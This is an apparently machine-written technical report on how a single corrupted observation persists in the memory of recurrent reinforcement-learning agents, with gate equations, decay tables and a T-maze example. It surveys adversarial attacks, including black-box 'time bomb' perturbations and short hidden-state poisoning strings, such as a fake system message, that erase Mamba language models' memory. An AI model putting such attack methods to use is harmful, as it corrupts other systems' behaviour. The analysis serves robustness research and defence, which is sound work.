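# Delayed and persistent effects of single perturbed observations on recurrent reinforcement-learning agents

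## Recurrent agents and a single perturbed observation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. Many agents carry a memory from one decision to the next, stored as a vector of numbers that a recurrent neural network updates at every step. If a sensor fails or an attacker tampers with the agent's input at one step, the faulty observation enters that memory. The agent may then act wrongly at once, or it may act correctly for a while and go wrong later, when its observations are accurate again.

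### The agent, its environment and its memory

At each time step t, the environment (a game, a simulator, a street) is in some state s_t. The agent picks an action a_t, the environment moves to its next state, and the agent receives a numerical reward r_t. The agent picks actions using its policy π, which assigns a probability to each available action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game of Pong. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

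An agent that sees the whole state needs no memory, because the current state contains everything an optimal policy could use. Most agents see only an observation o_t that omits part of the state, which is called partial observability. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) uses the standard example of Pong. A single frame shows where the ball and paddles are, but not which way the ball is moving, which the agent needs to know to place its paddle.

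One remedy is to show the policy several recent frames. The Deep Q-Network, an early agent that learned Atari games from the screen, took the last four screens as its input. Hausknecht and Stone found no game among the 49 in the original study that remained partially observable with four frames. But such an agent cannot use anything that happened more than four frames ago, and for some tasks no fixed number of frames is enough. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, sort their test games by how far back the reward depends on history. A constant number of past steps suffices in their version of Breakout, where the ball disappears from view, but in MineSweeper and a navigation task the relevant history grows with the length of the episode.

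The other remedy is recurrence. The agent keeps a hidden state h_t of fixed size and updates it with each new observation:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), with a_t drawn from π(· | h_t).

The function f is a learned network, commonly an LSTM (long short-term memory) or a GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both use learned gates to control what enters the memory and what stays there. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, one of which is called the cell state, and "hidden state" here refers to both. Many agents, including those of Wang and colleagues, also feed the previous action into f, so a wrong action itself affects the memory one step later.

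Hausknecht and Stone built an agent of this kind by replacing one layer of the Deep Q-Network with an LSTM and showing it a single frame per step. They tested it on Flickering Pong, in which each screen has an even chance of being blank. The agent played well even though no single frame showed the ball's velocity, so its LSTM had to combine information across frames.

Now suppose that the observation at step t is wrong and all the others are right. A memoryless policy, π(· | o_t), reads the wrong observation once. A policy with a four-frame stack reads it at steps t to t+3, after which the frame drops out of the stack. For a recurrent policy there is no such cut-off. Two steps later its hidden state is

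h_{t+2} = f(f(f(h_{t-1}, o_t), o_{t+1}), o_{t+2}),

with o_t still inside the innermost bracket. Nothing in the form of the equation removes it. Whether the trace fades, stays or grows depends on what f has learned to do, and on the observations that follow. (A wrong action can also change the environment itself, and that route is open for all three kinds of policy.)

Memory can also help the agent, since thirty good frames may outweigh one bad one. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, state as a general advantage that recurrent architectures limit the impact of a perturbation in a single frame because the policy draws on a sequence. Two studies support this view. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) reports that LSTM policies trained against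 a learned attacker were more robust than feed-forward ones on continuous-control tasks. Hausknecht and Stone trained agents on normal Atari games and then tested them on flickering screens. The recurrent agent kept more of its score than the one that used stacked frames at every level of flicker.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that their trained agents' memory did not smooth over an abnormal observation, and that one noisy frame could disturb the policy far into the future. The two sets of results probably conflict less than they seem to. A noise frame supplies false information rather than just withholding information, as a blank screen does. The LSTM policies of 2021 had trained under attack, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents had never met anything like the noise frames. Return under continuing attack is also a different measure from the state of the memory twenty steps after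 one bad frame.

### Who alters the observation, and by how much

An observation perturbation changes what the agent sees but not the true state of the environment. Much of the literature calls this a "state perturbation", which is misleading for newcomers. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the setting its usual formalization. An adversary ν replaces the state s with ν(s), the agent acts on ν(s), and the environment transitions from the true state s. In the paper's example, a car with an error in its GPS coordinates plans a sensible route from the wrong location and hits a wall. For a recurrent agent, the attacker adds δ_t to the observation o_t, and the perturbation enters through the update h̃_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t + δ_t), where the tilde marks a quantity from the perturbed run.

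The problem is trivial without limits on the attacker, so researchers set a perturbation budget that limits the size of each change and the number of attacked steps. The size limit is usually a bound ε on the change to every pixel or sensor value, |δ_t| ≤ ε. To limit the number of steps, *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) uses a switch b_t that is 1 when the attacker acts and 0 otherwise, and requires the sum of b_t over the episode to be at most a constant Γ. A single perturbed observation is the case Γ = 1.

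The effect of an attack depends heavily on how ε measures the size of the perturbation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) limited the change to each pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.001 they cut an agent's score by half or more in many cases, although the altered images become identical to the originals when rounded to 8-bit colour. When they instead limited the total change over the whole image, the best attack changed a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) questions whether a small ε captures the threat at all, noting that current defences based on generative diffusion models can mitigate bounded attacks even when ε is large.

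Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute which change to the input does the most harm. The robustness benchmark *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also gives the attacker the agent's internal representations, which for a recurrent agent include its current memory. A black-box attacker lacks the weights. Huang and colleagues let theirs train a substitute agent in the same environment and use perturbations computed on it against the target. These were less effective than white-box perturbations but still did significant damage in most games. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) is the most restrictive, allowing the attacker only to watch the agent play.

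Zhao and colleagues also rule out any change to past observations or to the agent's memory, so the attacker can affect the memory only through the present observation. This restriction exactly matches the problem of a single perturbed observation. The 2020 formal analysis assumes an adversary that looks only at the current state, and leaves other adversaries to future work. That assumption suits recurrent agents poorly, because the same altered frame may have a large effect with one hidden state and none with another.

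In the first attacks of this type on deep reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues perturbed every image of the episode. Their victims were feed-forward policies that read the last four frames. Others soon asked how many of those perturbations were necessary. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that perturbing every tenth frame of Pong did little harm. About the same number of perturbations, some 120 an episode, did much more harm when applied at moments when the agent's own estimate of future reward was high. Lin and colleagues did as much damage as the every-step attack on five Atari games while attacking a quarter as often. They show why with two frames of Pong, in which a perturbation makes the agent lose the point if the ball is close to the paddle but does no harm if the ball is far away.

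That last point holds for an attack that targets the present action. If the perturbation works through memory, the harmful perturbation may come well before the critical moment. The 2026 benchmark comes closer to testing this. It attacks Dreamer agents, which plan inside a learned model of the world and carry a recurrent state, by perturbing every frame, one half of the episode, or every nth frame. Attacking only the first half tests whether the agent recovers after the interference stops. Zhang and colleagues reason that drift in the recurrent state can persist beyond the attacked frame, but perturbing half an episode does not isolate the effect of a single perturbed frame.

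### Small optimised changes and large abnormal ones

Research on single perturbed observations mixes two kinds of disturbance. One is a small perturbation that an attacker computes for a particular network, within a budget ε. The other is a plainly abnormal observation, such as a frame of noise, a blank image or a reading from a broken sensor. This second kind can occur without an attacker, and it usually changes the observation by far more than any ε that an attack paper would allow.

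Wang and colleagues' finding is of the abnormal kind. They recorded episodes of trained agents, added varying amounts of noise to one past frame, and measured how the agent's later preferences among actions changed. They call the result recurrent state contamination. It shows that one observation can have a lasting effect on an agent's memory, in this case a linear recurrent unit (LRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, but not that an imperceptible change could have the same effect. Nor would a lasting effect from an imperceptible change imply that random noise would have one, since a network may be very sensitive to a change in one computed direction and barely affected by random noise of the same size.

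Studies disagree on how much more effective optimised perturbations are than random noise. Kos and Song found them to be orders of magnitude more effective on Pong. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 barely affected their agent and noise of 0.05 crippled it, while optimised perturbations succeeded at far lower levels. Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial samples often beat random Gaussian noise only marginally at lowering a score, and they argue that earlier studies should have used noise as the baseline. Part of the gap may arise because Kos and Song computed their perturbations from the victim's own weights, whereas Zhao and colleagues had no access to the victim. The comparison is more informative for delayed effects, because random noise can ruin a score but is not designed to change a chosen action several steps ahead. Zhao and colleagues claim that their perturbations can make such a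 change, and call the attack a time bomb.

### Immediate, delayed and persistent effects

A delivery robot in a hospital passes a sign that directs it to the second corridor on the left. Glare spoils one camera frame, and the robot registers the first corridor instead. For the next minute its view is clear and it drives straight ahead, as it would have done anyway, but then it turns left one corridor too early.

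The attacked step, t, is the step at which the observation is wrong, and the lag k is the number of steps after t. If the robot had swerved or braked as it passed the sign, that would have been an immediate effect, at lag 0. A delayed effect is a changed action or a failure that first appears after t, while the observations are clean, such as the robot's wrong turn. A persistent effect is any difference from the clean run that is still present many steps after t, such as the false direction that stayed in the robot's memory throughout the uneventful minute.

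A persistent effect does not always cause a failure. If a porter has closed the first corridor, the robot drives on to the second and arrives where it should, with the wrong direction still in memory. If it passes another sign on the way, the new reading may overwrite the old one, and the effect fades. A failure can be delayed even when the perturbation changes the agent's first action. For example, if a robot swerves at the sign and hits a trolley ten seconds later, the swerve may have caused the collision by changing the robot's position, without any effect through memory. Researchers have not agreed on how many steps an effect must last to count as persistent, so a claim of persistence means little unless the lag is reported.

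### Paired runs

All of these definitions compare what happened with what would have happened. In a simulator an experimenter can produce both. Paired runs use the same policy, the same starting state and the same random numbers. One run is clean, and the other has a perturbation at step t. The experimenter then compares them lag by lag, either in their actions or in the distance between their hidden states,

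d_k = ‖h̃_{t+k} − h_{t+k}‖.

The shared random numbers are necessary because many policies sample their actions randomly, so two clean runs with different draws would diverge. After the attacked step, the experimenter can let the agent act freely in both runs to see whether it fails. The experimenter can also feed both runs the same recorded observations, as Wang and colleagues did, so that the environment doesn't add further differences.

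Making the two runs truly equal is difficult. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The experiments attacked these policies with a printed-looking patch in the image, removed it, and resumed the same policy from the saved state. The lasting harm was in the physical positions of the robot and the objects, not in a recurrent memory, but the method also applies to recurrent agents. The simulator's standard snapshot omitted the gripper's internal command, the observation at the moment of resumption, and variables that fix the placement and appearance of objects. The missing command alone could shift the first resumed action by 0.148 on a normalised scale, and the missing object variables could change pixels by up to 198 of 255 levels. Any of these differences would have looked like an effect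 of the attack.

As a safeguard, they replay a run from its checkpoint with nothing changed and accept the checkpoint only if the actions, final step and outcome all match the original. For a recurrent agent, the checkpoint must also hold the hidden state, including the cell state of an LSTM. Wu and colleagues add further runs from the same starting point, including one with a random patch of the same size in the same place. A difference between the clean and attacked runs shows that the attack patch had an effect, but only the random-patch run can show whether that effect depended on the patch's design or whether covering that part of the image would have been enough.

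## How one observation enters an LSTM or GRU state and fades from it

The attacked step sets the initial distance d_k between paired runs, and how that distance changes afterward depends on how the memory updates. At each step, learned gates control how much old content an LSTM or GRU keeps and how much new content it adds. The equations are short enough to trace one altered observation through them by hand.

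### The LSTM and GRU equations

A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each unit of the memory, that multiplies another vector element by element (written ⊙). The network computes each gate from the current observation and its own previous output, using learned weights W and U, a learned bias b, and the sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An LSTM has three gates and a candidate, which is the new content on offer:

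f_t = σ(W_f o_t + U_f y_{t−1} + b_f) (forget gate)

i_t = σ(W_i o_t + U_i y_{t−1} + b_i) (input gate)

q_t = σ(W_q o_t + U_q y_{t−1} + b_q) (output gate)

g_t = tanh(W_g o_t + U_g y_{t−1} + b_g) (candidate)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t (cell state)

y_t = q_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) (output vector)

The forget gate sets the share of each old cell value that survives the step. The input gate sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, and the output gate sets how much of the cell c_t appears in the output vector y_t. The hidden state is the pair (c_t, y_t), but only y_t feeds into the policy and the next step's gates. Most papers write h for the output vector and o for the output gate, but this report uses h for the whole hidden state and o for the observation.

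A GRU has a single state vector and two gates. In the notation of Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, with a few letters changed:

z_t = σ(W_z o_t + U_z h_{t−1} + b_z) (update gate)

r_t = σ(W_r o_t + U_r h_{t−1} + b_r) (reset gate)

n_t = tanh(W_n o_t + U_n (r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) + b_n) (candidate)

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ n_t

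In a GRU, the update gate z_t is the retention factor, the share of the old state that is kept, and the candidate state fills the remaining 1 − z_t. Some papers swap the two, so a high z means fast replacement. The reset gate controls how much the old state contributes to the candidate. A GRU has no output gate, so the policy always receives the whole state.

### What the attacked step changes

At the attacked step the two runs have the same past and different observations. Subtracting the clean LSTM cell from the perturbed one gives

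c̃_t − c_t = (f̃_t − f_t) ⊙ c_{t−1} + (ĩ_t ⊙ g̃_t − i_t ⊙ g_t).

The first bracket is the change in how much old memory survives, and the second is the change in what the cell takes in. A single write, i ⊙ g, lies between −1 and 1 in each unit, so perturbing one observation always changes it by less than 2. The first bracket has no such fixed limit, because an LSTM cell can add up many writes and grow well beyond 1, and one observation that closes the forget gate removes nearly all of that sum. A GRU state stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there. A GRU also uses one gate to control both how much old content a unit keeps and how much new content it takes in, so an observation that increases the new content also reduces the old content kept.

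Gates protect the memory much better against small changes than against large ones. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 for a half-open gate but about 0.01 for a gate at 0.01, so a small change in input moves the nearly closed gate about 25 times less. A large enough change pushes the gate out of the sigmoid's flat region and opens it. An abnormal frame is therefore more likely to alter the memory than an imperceptibly perturbed one, but this is not certain. In an agent that sees images, the pixels pass through several network layers before reaching the gates, and these layers can amplify an optimised perturbation.

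### Decay when the gates stay fixed

From step t+1 the observations in both runs match again. Suppose for now that the gates and candidates match too. Both runs then write the same new content at every step, the writes cancel when one run is subtracted from the other, and only the forget gates are left:

c̃_{t+k} − c_{t+k} = (f_{t+1} ⊙ f_{t+2} ⊙ … ⊙ f_{t+k}) ⊙ (c̃_t − c_t).

For a GRU, the same subtraction gives a product of retention factors, z_{t+1} ⊙ … ⊙ z_{t+k}. In *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) derived the corresponding result for the content of the LSTM cell itself. They set the input to zero, ignored the output vector's influence on the gates and the candidate, and found that the content shrinks exponentially, by a factor of e every −1/ln f steps. Comparing paired runs requires only that the later inputs be equal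 in both runs, not that they be zero, but it still requires ignoring the output vector's influence.

If the retention factor is a constant f, the difference halves every ln 2 / (−ln f) steps, or about 0.69/(1 − f) steps when f is near 1. Raising f from 0.9 to 0.99, or from 0.99 to 0.999, therefore makes the half-life about ten times longer.

| Retention factor | Gate bias that gives it, with no other input | Half-life in steps | Share of the difference left after 40 steps |
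|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | practically none |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.0004% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 69 | 67% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 693 | 96% |

The designer chooses where a network starts on this scale. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) notes that a standard initialisation puts forget gates around 0.5, and that the common trick of raising the bias to 1.0 still gives a decay period, 1/(1 − f), of only about 3.7 steps. For tasks that need longer memory, *Slower is Better* (2021) describes chrono initialisation, which Tallec and Ollivier proposed in 2018. It draws the forget biases so that the gates start between 0.5 and 1 − 1/T_max, where T_max is the longest dependency the designer expects. With T_max = 100, the slowest units start at 0.99, and a false value stored in them would have a half-life of 69 steps. Because the cell has no separate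 mechanism for errors, this setting lets an agent remember a false cue for as long as a true one.

Training then moves the gates to different values. Mahto and colleagues used the average forget gate of each unit in an LSTM language model, trained on English text, to estimate that unit's timescale. An inverse gamma distribution with shape 1.4 fitted the estimates best. Under that distribution, about 97% of units have a timescale below ten steps and roughly one in 800 has one above a hundred. An agent trained on a task with long delays could well have more slow units than this language model.

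A single half-life is misleading when units forget at different rates. Suppose 99 units of a 100-unit state have a retention factor of 0.8, one has 0.999, and a bad observation shifts every unit by 0.1. The distance between the perturbed and unperturbed runs is 1.0 at the attacked step and about 0.10 twenty steps later, which looks like rapid recovery. Over the next 180 steps it falls only to 0.08, because almost all of the remaining difference is in the slow unit, and an agent whose policy relies on that unit has hardly recovered.

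### The linear recurrent unit

There is a cell for which the fixed-gate result is exact. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, removed the non-linearity from the recurrence of an ordinary recurrent network and called the result the linear recurrent unit, or LRU. The agents in which POPGym Arcade's creators found state contamination use this cell. Its update is

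h_t = Λh_{t−1} + γ ⊙ (B o_t),

where Λ is a diagonal matrix with fixed complex numbers λ_1, λ_2, … on the diagonal (its eigenvalues), B holds the input weights and γ scales the input to each unit. A perturbation δ in the input at step t leaves a difference of Λ^k(γ ⊙ Bδ) after k steps, so the difference in unit j shrinks as |λ_j|^k. Neither the earlier content of the memory nor the later observations have any effect on it, provided the later observations are the same in both runs.

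The training method keeps every |λ_j| below 1, so no difference can grow or last forever. Wang, He and Jin (2026) prove in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* that two LRU states driven by the same inputs approach each other at least as fast as ρ^k, where ρ is the largest |λ_j|. But the guarantee is weak in practice because designers want ρ close to 1. Orvieto and colleagues explain that with eigenvalues near zero, the signal from early inputs dies out before the network can use it. One of their plots, in effect a single-observation experiment, shows the response to an input that is 1 at the first step and 0 for the following 16,000, with eigenvalue magnitudes of about 0.99995. About 45% of the initial response remains at the end.

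Two further features of the LRU affect when a trace becomes visible. First, the scale γ is initialized to √(1 − |λ|²), so slow units take in less of each observation. With this scale, a unit with |λ| = 0.999 takes in about a tenth as much as a unit with |λ| = 0.9, but after 40 steps it holds more than six times as much of the perturbation. Second, the λ_j are complex, so each difference rotates as it shrinks. The layer above receives only the real part of a weighted sum, so a unit's contribution can be near zero at one lag and large a few steps later, which can delay the effect of a perturbation even though the memory is linear.

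### When the gates respond to the difference

In an LSTM or GRU, the gates depend on the previous state, so two runs with different states will generally have different gates even when their observations match. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) classifies recurrent cells by how their updates depend on the previous state. The LRU update is linear in that state. The LSTM update is linear in the cell state for given gates, but the gates are non-linear functions of the previous output. The GRU update is non-linear. Simplified versions called minLSTM and minGRU compute their gates from the observation alone, so the product formula is again exact for them whenever the later observations match.

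For a GRU, the effect of a small difference δh_{t−1} one step later has three sources, which Can and colleagues write out as

δh_t = [Z_t + (1 − Z_t) N′_t U_n (R_t + H_{t−1} R′_t U_r) + (H_{t−1} − N_t) Z′_t U_z] δh_{t−1}.

Capital letters denote the vectors from the GRU equations placed on the diagonal of a matrix, and primes denote derivatives. The first term, Z_t, is direct retention of the old state and the only term in the fixed-gate formula. The middle term arises because a different old state produces a different candidate. The last term arises because a different old state also produces a different update gate. Its factor is H_{t−1} − N_t, so a change in the gate matters only where the old state and the candidate differ. Over k steps, the matrices for each step multiply. The runs converge if every matrix shrinks all differences, but if some matrices stretch the difference left by the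 perturbation, it can grow from almost nothing.

In an LSTM, a difference in the cell caused by a false value can influence the next step's gates only through the output vector, which the output gate controls. The difference decays most predictably when the output gate is nearly shut. It then has almost no effect on the output vector, so the other gates are almost the same in both runs and the difference decays at very nearly the forget-gate rate.

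A difference can also last forever, and a single GRU unit is enough to show how. Wang, He and Jin construct one with both gates fixed at ½, so that it follows

w_t = ½w_{t−1} + ½tanh(2w_{t−1}).

The candidate feeds the old value back into the unit, which gives the unit stable resting points at about +0.96 and −0.96 and an unstable one at 0. Two runs that start at 0 and +0.96 therefore stay exactly that far apart, even though the retention factor of ½ would suggest a half-life of one step. No observation reaches this unit in the construction, so it demonstrates a lasting effect of the starting state rather than of an input.

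Adding the observation inside the tanh turns it into an example of the second kind. Suppose the unit rests at +0.96 while the observations are 0. A single observation of −3.5 drops it to +0.02, but about 14 steps later it is back above +0.9, and it eventually recovers completely. A single observation of −4 drops it to −0.006, past the balance point, and about 17 steps later it has passed −0.9 on its way to the other resting point, where it stays. The two perturbed runs differ by 0.025 immediately after the attacked step, so an experimenter who measured only the size of the disturbance at that step could not tell them apart. An experimenter who averaged over many perturbations would report a half-life that describes neither run.

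How common such behaviour is in real networks depends on their weights. Can and colleagues worked out the answer for large GRUs and LSTMs with random weights and no changing input. For a GRU at rest with all its units at zero, small differences die out if

z + (1 − z)·r·a < 1,

where z and r are the gate values and a measures the size of the recurrent weights in the candidate. This simplifies to r·a < 1, and the retention factor drops out. A slow update gate stretches the time a difference takes to fade or grow, but does not settle which of the two happens. For an LSTM the condition is f + q·i·a < 1, and here the forget gate does count. At f = 0.98 the remaining product has to stay below 0.02, so an LSTM with long memory is stable only if little of its output feeds back into its cells.

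With their biases at zero, random GRUs forget all differences when a is below about 1.4 and behave chaotically when it is above 2, so even tiny differences grow. In between, the result depends on the reset gate. Can and colleagues also found that update gates that switch sharply between open and shut can hold a GRU near the border between forgetting and chaos, where differences neither grow nor fade much. Training changes all these quantities, so the thresholds do not carry over to a trained agent. Can and colleagues link the border case to a 2019 finding by Maheswaranathan and colleagues that trained gated networks tend towards a line attractor, a continuous line of resting points. A push along this line moves the memory to a new resting point, and the dynamics do not push it back.

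A state can also settle into a repeating cycle rather than a single value. An attacker who controls training can deliberately build a memory that switches in this way.

### Writing false content and erasing true content

The two brackets in the equation for the attacked step correspond to two kinds of damage. A bad observation can write false information into the memory, such as a cue that never appeared. It can also close the forget gate for one step and erase correct information stored earlier.

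If a cell retains 90% of its content at each step, less than 2% of any false content remains after 40 steps. An agent that depends only on recent observations recovers long before then, but forgetting quickly does not necessarily make a memory robust.

When a perturbation instead erases a memory, the difference between the perturbed and clean runs shrinks only as fast as the clean run loses that memory. Suppose that the cell holds a cue as the value 0.8 and one abnormal frame drives the forget gate to zero. The perturbed run loses the cue, so the two runs differ by the full value that the clean run still holds. If the clean run keeps the cue until the agent needs it, the perturbed run is at a disadvantage throughout. If the runs do converge, it is because the clean run has lost the cue too, so convergence does not mean that the perturbed run has recovered.

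Wang, He and Jin make a related distinction between forgetting an initial state and forgetting an input. A guarantee that a memory will lose every trace of its initial state, given identical inputs from then on, does not establish whether the memory still holds the past input that the task requires.

Whether erasure matters depends on what the agent observes next. In Pong, the ball is visible in every frame, so the agent can re-estimate its velocity from two or three frames. But if a cue appears only once, the agent cannot recover it from later observations. Resetting the memory after every suspicious frame would also erase such cues, because a reset removes true content along with false.

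A bad observation cannot cause erasure in this strict sense in an LRU, because the LRU's retention factors are constants. The observation can add to the state but cannot make it drop what it already holds, though the layers that read the state may still be unable to separate the added content from the old. Erasure can occur in GRUs, LSTMs and newer cells whose retention depends on the input.

The clearest evidence of erasure concerns one of these newer cells and comes from outside reinforcement learning. Mamba language models carry a recurrent state through a text, whereas most language models are Transformers, which can access earlier words directly. Mamba updates its state much as the LRU does, except that each token (a word or part of a word) determines how much of the old state is kept. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language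 Models*, looked for short strings that would erase this state.

Their argument treats erasing and writing separately. If every token in the string multiplies the old state by at most ρ, with ρ below 1, then L tokens leave at most ρ^L of it. The last token meanwhile writes new content of size m. The new content outweighs the old once

L > log(‖h‖/m) / (−log ρ).

With ρ = 0.3 and an old state twenty times the size of the write, three tokens are enough. In practice, the strings were six tokens long, and each token was chosen by trying 1,000 random ones. After the best string, the state of the model's first layer pointed in almost the same direction whether or not other text came before the string (cosine similarity 0.997, where 1 means identical directions).

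To test whether this affected behaviour, they gave the model Mamba-2.8b the abstract of a scientific paper, then a short string such as a fake system message about lost memory, then six other abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score fell by an average of 62% across seven strings, but from a low starting score of 0.242. Its accuracy started at 61.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Five of the strings lowered accuracy by between five and eight percentage points, and the other two had no significant effect. Transformers did not get worse with the same strings. One of them, SmolLM3-3B, answered nearly every question correctly with or without them.

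A fake reply stating that the information had been flagged as safe and kept lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a matching reply stating that it had been deleted, so the model was not simply following an instruction to forget. Erasure does not explain everything, though. Most of the strings that a genetic algorithm produced overwrote the first layer more thoroughly but did less harm, so later layers must matter too. The one string that worked against Jamba, a much larger hybrid of Mamba and Transformer layers, contained an end-of-text marker and also worked against a pure Transformer, which has no recurrent state to corrupt.

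These attacks used several tokens rather than one and were tested on a single retrieval task. The mechanism carries over to an LSTM agent because an LSTM's forget gate also depends on the current input. The practical consequence also carries over. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) describes information that the model read before such an attack as irrecoverable, and therefore presents a detector that flags the strings before the model reads them.

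### A worked example in a T-maze

A T-maze is a simple memory test. The agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor, walks to a junction where it can no longer see the cue, and has to turn left or right according to the cue. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

One LSTM unit stores the cue. A cue for "left" sets its cell to +0.8, but perturbing that one observation sets it to −0.3 instead. In the corridor, the input gate is shut, so the unit takes in nothing new, and the forget gate is 0.98. The output gate is 0.02 from the cue to the end of the corridor and opens to 0.9 at the junction, 40 steps after the cue. The agent walks forward in the corridor whatever the unit holds. At the junction, it turns left if the unit's output is positive and right if it is negative.

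At the cue, the clean output is 0.02 × tanh(0.8) = +0.013 and the perturbed output is 0.02 × tanh(−0.3) = −0.006. They differ by about 0.02, and the agent takes the same action in both runs. Over the next 40 steps, both cell values shrink to 0.98⁴⁰ (about 0.446) of their size at the cue, reaching +0.357 and −0.134. When the output gate then opens, the clean output is 0.9 × tanh(0.357) = +0.31 and the perturbed output is 0.9 × tanh(−0.134) = −0.12, and the perturbed agent turns right.

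The difference in the cell has more than halved on the way, from 1.1 to 0.49, while the difference in the output has grown more than twentyfold. Changing one gate at a time shows which is responsible for what:

| Forget gate | Output gate in the corridor | Output at the cue, clean and perturbed | Output at the junction, clean and perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | +0.013 and −0.006 | +0.31 and −0.12 |
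| 0.98 | 0.9 | +0.60 and −0.26 | +0.31 and −0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | +0.013 and −0.006 | +0.011 and −0.004 |

With the output gate fully open, the result at the junction is the same, but the outputs already differ by 0.86 at the cue, so the closed output gate causes the delay. With a forget gate of 0.9, almost nothing remains at the junction in either run, so the high forget gate causes the persistence. Lowering the forget gate does not protect the agent. The signs in the last row are still opposite, and the clean agent now retains so little of the cue that a small bias or a little noise from other units would determine which way it turns.

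A perturbation can change the cell a lot without causing a wrong turn. If it had set the cell to +0.1 instead of −0.3, the runs would have differed by 0.7 at the cue and still by 0.31 at the junction. The output there would have been +0.04, so the agent would still have turned left.

A perturbation can also erase a cue that was stored correctly. Suppose the agent in the same maze reads the cue correctly, but one abnormal frame halfway down the corridor pushes the forget gate from 0.98 to 0.05 for a single step, with nothing new written to the state. At the junction the output is +0.016, compared with +0.31 in the clean run. The sign is still right, but the signal is about twenty times weaker, so the agent is close to guessing. The perturbed cue, by contrast, made the agent turn the wrong way with a fairly clear signal.

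MemoryChain, a task Wang, He and Jin used to test recurrent agents, has nearly the same structure. The agent receives one bit at the first step, then only zeros, and has to report the bit at the end. Trained GRU agents reported it correctly every time at delays of up to 128 steps, and trained LRU agents at up to 512. GRUs also managed 128 steps when their recurrent weights stayed at their random starting values and only the layers around them were trained. Wang, He and Jin did not perturb the bit, but the agents can succeed only if the first observation still controls the last action. An agent that received the wrong bit could not correct it from the zeros that follow.

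## Whether memory or the environment carries the delay

In the T-maze, the agent walks forward regardless of what its memory holds, so a wrong turn at the junction can only come from memory. In most tasks, a perturbed observation can also cause a later failure by changing the agent's physical situation. For example, the robot that swerves at the sign later hits a trolley because its position has changed. A late failure alone therefore does not show that anything corrupted the agent's memory.

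### The joint state

The two explanations are easier to separate if we treat the agent and its environment as one system. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the environment state s_t and the hidden state h_t into a joint state x_t = (s_t, h_t). A difference between paired runs can lie in either part and can pass from one to the other at each step.

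A Jacobian, which is a matrix of partial derivatives, describes how small differences pass. Write δs_t and δh_t for the differences between the two runs. The environment moves first and the agent then observes it, so

δs_{t+1} = E δs_t + A δh_t

δh_{t+1} = M δh_t + O δs_{t+1}.

E describes how the environment carries a difference forward by itself, as when a displaced ball stays displaced. A describes how a different memory leads to a different action, which changes the environment. O describes how a different environment leads to a different observation, which changes the memory. M describes how the memory carries a difference forward when the observations match, which is the case that the gate equations covered. Substituting the first line into the second gives a two-by-two block Jacobian:

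| | From δs_t | From δh_t |
|---|---|---|
| To δs_{t+1} | E | A |
| To δh_{t+1} | OE | M + OA |

The environment is the same in both runs at the attacked step, so δs_t = 0 and the perturbation changes only h_t. The difference can then stay in memory through M, enter the environment through A, or do both. Once in the environment, it can persist there through E and return to memory through O.

The environment can produce a long delay without help from memory. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025) derives the block matrix for a linear recurrent network that pushes a mass along a line towards a target and observes only the mass's position. The OA term vanishes in this task because a push changes the velocity first and the position one step later. Differences fade only if all eigenvalues of the whole matrix are below 1 in magnitude, so the network's own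 eigenvalues alone do not determine whether they fade.

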